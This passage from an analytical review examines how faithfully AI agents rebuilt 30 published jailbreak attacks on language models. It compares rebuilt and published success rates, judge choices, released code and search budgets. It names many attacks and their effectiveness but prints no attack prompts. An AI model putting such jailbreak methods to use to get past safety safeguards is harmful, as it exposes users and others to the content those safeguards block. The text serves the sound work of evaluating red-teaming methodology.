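Three of the 30 gaps in the table don't match the success rates printed beside them. Those rates give a gap of +1.8 points for QueryAttack (printed as +1.2), −4.2 for RTS-Attack (printed as −2.2) and −9.5 for TrojFill (printed as −6.3). The reported average gap of +0.26 points is correct, but the average absolute gap is 5.9 points, not the reported 5.7. Fourteen attacks did better than published, 14 did worse and two matched exactly.

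An average gap near zero is a poor guide to any one attack, because large gaps in opposite directions cancel. Eighteen attacks came within five points of their published rates, but six differed by more than ten. Whether an attack scored above or below its published rate depended on how high that rate was.

| Published success rate | Attacks | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80% | 9 | +5.7 |
| 80% to below 90% | 6 | +0.8 |
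| 90% or more | 15 | −3.2 |

An attack with a published success rate of 98% has almost no room to improve, and a very high rate is more likely to have come from a lucky run, so some of this pattern would appear even if every attack were rebuilt perfectly. Seventeen of the 30 rebuilt rates are even whole percentages, which suggests that many of the tests used 50 requests. In a test of that size, the measured rate for an attack with a true rate of 80% would be off by four or five points on average. Chance could therefore account for much of the typical gap of 5.9 points.

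The repair rule is harder to defend because it can raise the average but never lower it. If a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points short, another agent looked for the cause and changed the program. Fang and colleagues kept the new version only if its success rate was at least as high as before. They had no similar process for the four attacks that overshot by more than ten points.

Repair had a moderate effect. Fang and colleagues report that it shrank the average gap for six attacks from −16.2 to −7.6 points. Without those gains, the average for all 30 attacks would have been about −1.5. (The table lists the six attacks' average after repair as −5.7, which would make the overall figure −1.8.) If a matching rule had instead reduced the four attacks that exceeded their published rates to those rates, the overall average would have been −1.9. On any of these figures, the agents' average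 was close to the published results, but slightly below them rather than slightly above.

The largest overshoot was for SATA-MLM, which scored 88% when rebuilt, compared with a published 68%. Fang and colleagues attribute the increase to better retries and fewer invalid attempts, so their version is an improved attack rather than a more faithful copy. A new attack that failed to beat it might still have beaten the original.

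Fang and colleagues also changed the judge for three attacks, using GPT-4o where the original papers had used people to decide which answers counted. Two of those attacks scored 6.0 and 4.2 points lower than in the original papers, and the third scored 2.0 points higher. The results of Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the change of judge alone could easily produce gaps of that size.

Fang and colleagues also compared four rebuilt programs with the released code by hand. All four passed, scoring 12 to 16 out of 16. This is better evidence of a faithful rebuild than a matching success rate, although it covers few attacks and the system's builders did the scoring. The scores bore little relation to how closely the attacks matched their published success rates. TrojFill scored 15 but fell 9.5 percentage points short of its published rate, while the lowest-scoring attack was within five points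 of its own.

ISA had the largest shortfall, 16 points, and repair didn't help. The core of the rebuilt program already matched the released code. Fang and colleagues suspect the gap comes from details such as message formatting and the limit on answer length, which checking the algorithm would not reveal.

### What released code adds

Fang and colleagues had the agents rebuild five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the code as well, to see how much the released code helped. They report that the average success rate rose from 66.5% to 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. The middle column below comes from subtracting the gains they list for each attack.

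| Attack | Published | From the paper alone (calculated) | With released code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 100% | 51.4% | 100% |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 53.2% | 88.0% |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 54.3% | 64.4% |
| EquaCode | 87.1% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| ABJ | 82.1% | 81.8% | 87.0% |

The gains listed for the five attacks average 20.8 points, one more than the reported 19.8. The choice of attacks matters more than this discrepancy. Fang and colleagues picked some of the five because they had risen furthest above their published rates, so the average gain for all 22 attacks with code is probably smaller.

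Released code made every attack stronger but didn't always bring it closer to the published result. GTA, a long program with many settings, reached just over half its published success rate without the code and all of it with the code. The other four attacks differed from their published rates by an average of 6.3 points when the agents had only the paper and 12.6 points when they had the code. Code evidently prevents serious failures with complicated attacks, and it may also give the agents more to improve.

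The full set of 30 attacks shows the same pattern. On average, the eight without usable code scored 4.5 points below their published rates, while the 22 with code scored 2.0 points above theirs. All three attacks with human judges are among the eight, but excluding them widens the shortfall to 5.5 points. A baseline rebuilt from a paper alone is therefore more likely to be too weak, which makes a new attack look better by comparison.

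The agents affect the result, and a bad plan can greatly weaken a baseline. When Fang and colleagues gave the planning job to a different language model, GTA's success rate dropped from 100% to 46%, although it was 94% with no planner. ReNeLLM dropped from 72.4% to 54.0%, while a simpler attack gained slightly.

The agents aim to match the paper and use the released code to settle what the paper leaves open. If they rebuilt TextFooler this way, they could well restore the division by π that the released code omits. Their version would then be closer to the paper but further from the program used for other people's baselines.

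### Equal budgets or the authors' defaults

Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on ten victim models with one judge, but let each attack keep its original budget. They argue that a common limit could make a method work differently than intended. The success rates therefore reflect differences in budget as well as in attack method. PAIR and GTA succeeded often but used far more tokens per request than ReNeLLM or EquaCode, which did nearly as well.

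The 2026 revision of *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives its own attack and four baselines 300 search steps each, which is a reduction for three of the baselines.

| Baseline | Default steps | Steps allowed | Average success rate | Hours for 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG | 500 | 300 | 53.2% | 14.7 |
| AdvPrefix | 1,000 | 300 | 29.0% | 23.2 |
| COLD-Attack | 2,000 | 300 | 47.0% | 1.7 |

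The new attack averaged 98.8% on the same four models. Xiu and colleagues chose 300 steps because their own attack usually succeeds within that limit, so the shared limit favors it. In the main test of their attack, on 40 models, they set no limit because, they explain, a fixed cap would leave the hardest requests unsolved and produce a "deflated ASR" (attack success rate). Limiting COLD-Attack to 15% of its usual steps deflates its success rate in the same way. Its settings also change gradually during a run, so Xiu and colleagues had to compress that schedule, and the shortened version is not quite the published method.

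Equal step counts don't mean equal running time either. On Llama-3-8B, the model used for the times in the table, the new attack took 3.7 hours and needed at most about 19 steps per request, estimated from its average in the 40-model test. At that pace, 300 steps on every request would take more than 57 hours, while COLD-Attack finished its 300 in 1.7. A limit of 3.7 hours would have helped COLD-Attack by allowing it about 650 steps, but hurt I-GCG and AdvPrefix by allowing them only about 75 and 50.

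The new attack also has an advantage in how success is judged. During its search, it uses GPT-4o to score possible answers on five qualities, and Xiu and colleagues use the same model and qualities to decide which attacks succeeded. The baselines don't use those scores. The budget and the judge are unlikely to explain all of the attack's 45.6-point lead over the best baseline, but the experiment isn't enough to determine how much they explain.

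Comparing attacks at equal budgets shows which one to use when time or queries are limited, so a paper that claims a better search method needs this comparison. A paper that claims a model is safe needs to test it against attacks at their default settings, which better show how much damage an attack can do when its user follows the instructions. Reporting the result of a shortened baseline run as the strength of the published attack is a mistake.

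The Munich toolbox tests the victim model at every step of the search. It records queries, running time and computation separately for finding a prompt and for collecting answers. For attacks like GCG, which do the same thing at each step, one long run therefore gives a success rate for every smaller budget. COLD-Attack would need a separate run for each budget, because the first 300 steps of a 2,000-step schedule differ from a 300-step schedule.
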